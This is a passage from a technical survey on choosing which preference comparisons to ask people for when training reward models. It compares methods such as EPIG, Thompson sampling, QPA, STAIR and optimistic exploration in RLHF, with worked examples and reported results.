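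The gap between the two measures has no upper limit. In an example from Bickford Smith and colleagues, a Gaussian process has one input, and only its predictions between 0 and 1 matter. Ten noisy measurements, taken at every multiple of 10 from 10 to 100, provide 5 bits of information about the function as a whole but practically none about those predictions. As more measurements are added and spaced farther apart, the total information grows without limit, while the information about the predictions that matter approaches zero.

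Large pools make this worse, because they contain more unusual cases. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that information gain did far worse than random selection on an artificial task with two categories, 100,000 candidates and 50 labels, while EPIG did well. In another test, a neural network had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers. EPIG clearly beat information gain, and it still performed strongly when the researchers drew the target cases from the whole pool, as a developer would have to do without knowing the target.

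These tests involved classification, not preferences. The closest evidence on preferences is the Parkinson's disease simulation, where a targeted rule sometimes beat information gain. EPIG also takes more computation than information gain, roughly 100 times as much per candidate with 100 target queries.

*When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to pretrained models that predict entries in a table from labeled examples, without retraining. The program adds a candidate to the examples with each possible label in turn and measures how the target predictions change. If no label would change them, the candidate scores zero.

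Zhao and Jun's rule, which drops a query once the sign of its score gap is clear, is also designed for prediction. But it would still compare B with C if that pair were in its pool, because it treats every pair in the pool as equally important.

### Finding the best option

In a dueling bandit problem, a system repeatedly picks two options, learns which one a person prefers, and tries to pick better options over time. The usual measure of failure is regret, which grows each round by the average amount the two chosen options fall short of the best one. Comparing B with C adds 4.5, because one falls 3 short of A, the best option, and the other 6. Comparing A with itself adds nothing.

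Thompson sampling, which picks the option that scores highest under one randomly drawn setting, suits this aim. It will often pick an option that might be the best, but never one that cannot be, however uncertain its score. In the example, it picks A on every draw.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to whole policies. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

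1. Fit the reward weights to the answers so far.
2. Draw new weights from a normal distribution centered on that estimate, with more spread in directions that past comparisons cover poorly.
3. Train a policy to maximize the reward under the drawn weights.
4. Ask a person to compare one run of this policy with one run of the previous policy.

Regret provably grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. The bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible score gap. For a gap of 10, this factor is about 150.

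Regret is the right measure when the people answering are users who are harmed by poor options. When they are paid annotators, only the final policy may matter, because an annotator loses nothing by reading a bad response. For that case, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues offer a variant that centers the distribution in step 2 on zero, so the draws depend only on uncertainty.

Preferential Bayesian optimization also looks for the best option, usually with a Gaussian process. A common rule is expected improvement. If the score gap between a candidate and the best option so far has posterior mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected improvement is

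μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its bell curve. Suppose the best summary so far has 150 words. A 200-word summary with a gap of −0.5 ± 1 has an expected improvement of 0.20. A 500-word summary with a gap of −5 ± 2 has one of only 0.004, although its score is more uncertain. Information gain could still favor comparing two very long summaries. If the gap between them is 0 ± 2, the answer provides 0.54 bits, against 0.26 for comparing 200 words with 150.

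Maximum regret, a rule that Wilde and colleagues proposed in 2020, targets uncertainty that could lead to bad behavior. It finds two plausible reward functions where the best behavior under each would score badly under the other, and shows the person those two behaviors. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) note in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that this rule finds the best behavior faster than information gain does. However, it requires computing the best behavior for any given reward function, which is often too slow.

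### Rewards that lead to the same behavior

Ellis and colleagues propose a rule that lets the designer define which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a function f(θ, θ′) that measures how well two parameter settings agree for the purpose at hand. The rule picks the query with the highest expected agreement after the answer:

score = Σ E[P(y|θ) P(y|θ′) f(θ, θ′)] / P(y)

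The sum is over the possible answers y, and the average is over pairs of settings drawn from the current posterior. A program can therefore score every candidate with the same draws, without updating the posterior for each possible answer.

In the three-response example, suppose f is 1 when two settings have the same favorite response and 0 otherwise. Every setting's favorite is A, so every query scores 1 and none is worth asking. If f is 1 only when two settings rank all three responses in the same order, agreement starts at 50%, and comparing B with C raises it to an expected 91%. Information gain is the special case in which f is the log of the posterior probability after the answer.

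The researchers tested versions of their rule on problems where the reward model would later be used on different cases from those in its training queries. In one, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, and a different model of arm then had to use the learned reward. In another, the training queries compared Reddit comments about pets' health, and the test comments were about philosophy. The new rule beat information gain on both problems and on an artificial one, improving how well the learned rewards transferred by up to 85%.

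Simulated people gave all the answers, and even on the Reddit comments their preferences were random weightings of features such as reading level. On those comments, a version of f aimed at predicting choices beat one aimed at the ranking measure, even when scored by that measure. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the method chooses one query at a time. They have not yet extended the rule to neural networks.

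### Behavior the policy has abandoned

A robot that learns by trial and error usually stores its past behavior and reuses it for training. PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021, also selects its queries from this store, typically the clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. These can include clips from early in training, but comparing two ways of falling over rarely helps a robot that has already learned to walk.

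Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that PEBBLE often selected clips of behavior that the current policy would hardly ever produce. To fix this, they chose clips at random from the most recent runs, usually the last ten, without estimating uncertainty. Their full method, QPA, also trains the policy more often on recent behavior and cuts each labeled pair of clips into 20 shorter pairs.

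The table shows results averaged over five runs with simulated answers. The results are total reward for the first four tasks and the percentage of successful attempts for the last two.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
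| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

The results for the drawer and the door are weak evidence, because the standard deviation for PEBBLE was about 40 percentage points on both. The table also shows only the combined effect of all three changes. In a separate test on three walking and running tasks, Hu and colleagues added only the new query selection to PEBBLE, and performance still improved considerably. Taking 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store made QPA worse. QPA also did better than PEBBLE on cheetah running when trained with 100 answers from two real people.

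Later results are less favorable. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on six robot arm tasks, and each succeeded 53% of the time on average. QPA was much better at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) and much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). Their own method picks clips with plenty of movement in clearly different directions. It reached 86% when they added it to PEBBLE, but better queries may not explain the whole gain because the method also changes how the robot explores.

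Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, keep ensemble disagreement but combine it with a measure of relevance. To open a door, a robot has to reach the handle and then pull it. Comparing a clip of reaching with a clip of pulling shows which stage people value more, but the robot has to do both anyway. Comparing two ways of pulling shows it how to pull. Their rule scores a pair of clips as

(c₁ − stage difference) × (c₂ + disagreement)

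where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The stage difference depends on how easily the current policy can get from the situations in one clip to those in the other, so it changes as the robot learns. The table shows how often the robot opened the door, with simulated answers.

| Labels | PEBBLE | STAIR |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 29% | 78% |
| 5,000 | 86% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 100% |

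STAIR did better with 5,000 labels than PEBBLE did with 10,000. PEBBLE also selected queries by disagreement, so on this task uncertainty became much more useful once the selection rule took relevance into account. Luan and colleagues report that STAIR also beat PEBBLE on single-stage tasks, but only matched other recent methods there.

Query-policy misalignment does not arise when all the queries come from the current policy, as in the online training of language models. It is a greater risk with a stored pool of response pairs.

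### Optimism and uninformative comparisons

Fresh responses can still lead to the wrong comparisons. Many theoretical algorithms for online training use optimism, giving uncertain responses a bonus so that the policy tries them. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so the algorithm must measure the bonus relative to a reference policy. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show what can happen when the comparisons do not involve the responses the reference policy favors.

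One example has a single prompt, a good response with a true score of 1, and two poor responses with true scores of 0. An existing algorithm, VPO, draws both responses in each query from its current policy. The fixed reference policy mostly generates the good response.

1. The initial policy writes each response a third of the time, so there is a 4/9 chance that the first query contains only poor responses.
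2. The answer then reveals nothing about the good response. The bonus is largest when other responses appear far better than those of the reference policy, so VPO gives the good response the lowest possible score, 0, and at least one poor response the highest, r_max.
3. The next policy writes the good response with a probability of at most 1/(2 + exp(r_max/β)), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.
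4. The next query therefore almost always contains only poor responses again.

Li and Yan prove that the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying at least 0.5 below the best achievable value of the penalized objective for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds. If r_max is 1, that is about 11,000 rounds when β is 0.1 and 243 million when β is 0.05.

Drawing one of the two responses from a fixed reference policy would solve this case but create another problem. Suppose that policy nearly always produces a terrible response, and two much better responses have scores that differ by 2. Almost every query then pairs a good response with the terrible one, so the answers are predictable and do not show which good response is better.

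Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy and measure the bonus relative to the current policy. The standard of comparison therefore improves with the policy. They prove that regret after T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), times factors that are only polynomial in the number of responses and the range of scores. The bound assumes that the starting model does not too strongly favor responses that people dislike. Halving the average regret takes about 4.3 times as many labels when β is 0.1 and eight times as many when β is 1. In earlier guarantees, regret grew more slowly with T, as √T, but with factors exponential in r_max/β. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) had already removed the exponential dependence on the range of scores.

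The guarantee covers a single prompt and assumes that each response's score is unrelated to the others. A language model can write far too many responses to score each one separately. The paper also contains no experiments. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also compares responses from the current and previous policies, and extends the theory to other kinds of penalty.

Researchers disagree about how to design the bonus and whether training needs one. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues that existing bonuses fail to produce optimism when combined with the usual penalty. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bases its bonus on which kinds of response past comparisons have covered poorly, and reports better results than strong existing methods. But *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*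 (2025) proves that an algorithm can learn efficiently without optimism by following its current estimates. In Li and Yan's first example, training without the bonus would create no incentive to push the good response's score to the bottom.

### When the later use is unknown

A query-selection rule designed for one use can be a poor choice if that use changes. Developers often train several policies on the same labels, and reinforcement learning changes which responses the reward model has to score. *PrefPI* (2026), a study of steering robots toward new behavior, warns that a reward model trained only on the initial policy's behavior could become unreliable as the policy moves away from it. The researchers therefore collect new labels and update the reward model in every round for the methods that use one.

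Training also pushes the policy toward any response with a high score, including ones nobody expected. The reward model needs to score bad responses below good ones, but it does not need to rank the bad ones correctly among themselves. If every plausible setting wrongly gives some untested response a score of 6, the policy will learn to write it instead of A. Queries limited to the current policy's responses may not reveal the error until the policy has already shifted toward that response.

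Hu and colleagues found that older clips made QPA worse, but this does not settle whether broader queries help. Those clips showed behavior the robot no longer used, while the argument for broader queries is about behavior it may try next. Hu and colleagues also tested their final policies only on the task they were trained on.

A developer can often compromise by choosing a broader target. In the example of length and code, the program selects a length query first when the target contains 10% code. If the developer expects the reader's needs to change and sets the share of code to 50%, EPIG is 0.27 bits for the code query and 0.16 for the length query, so the program selects the code query first. A second code query would then have an EPIG of only 0.04 bits, so the program selects the length query next. With the one code label, the model can predict the reader's choices about code 90% of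 the time instead of 50%. With thousands of unknown preferences, covering every possible use would take far more labels, and the developer would have to decide which uses are likely enough to justify collecting them.
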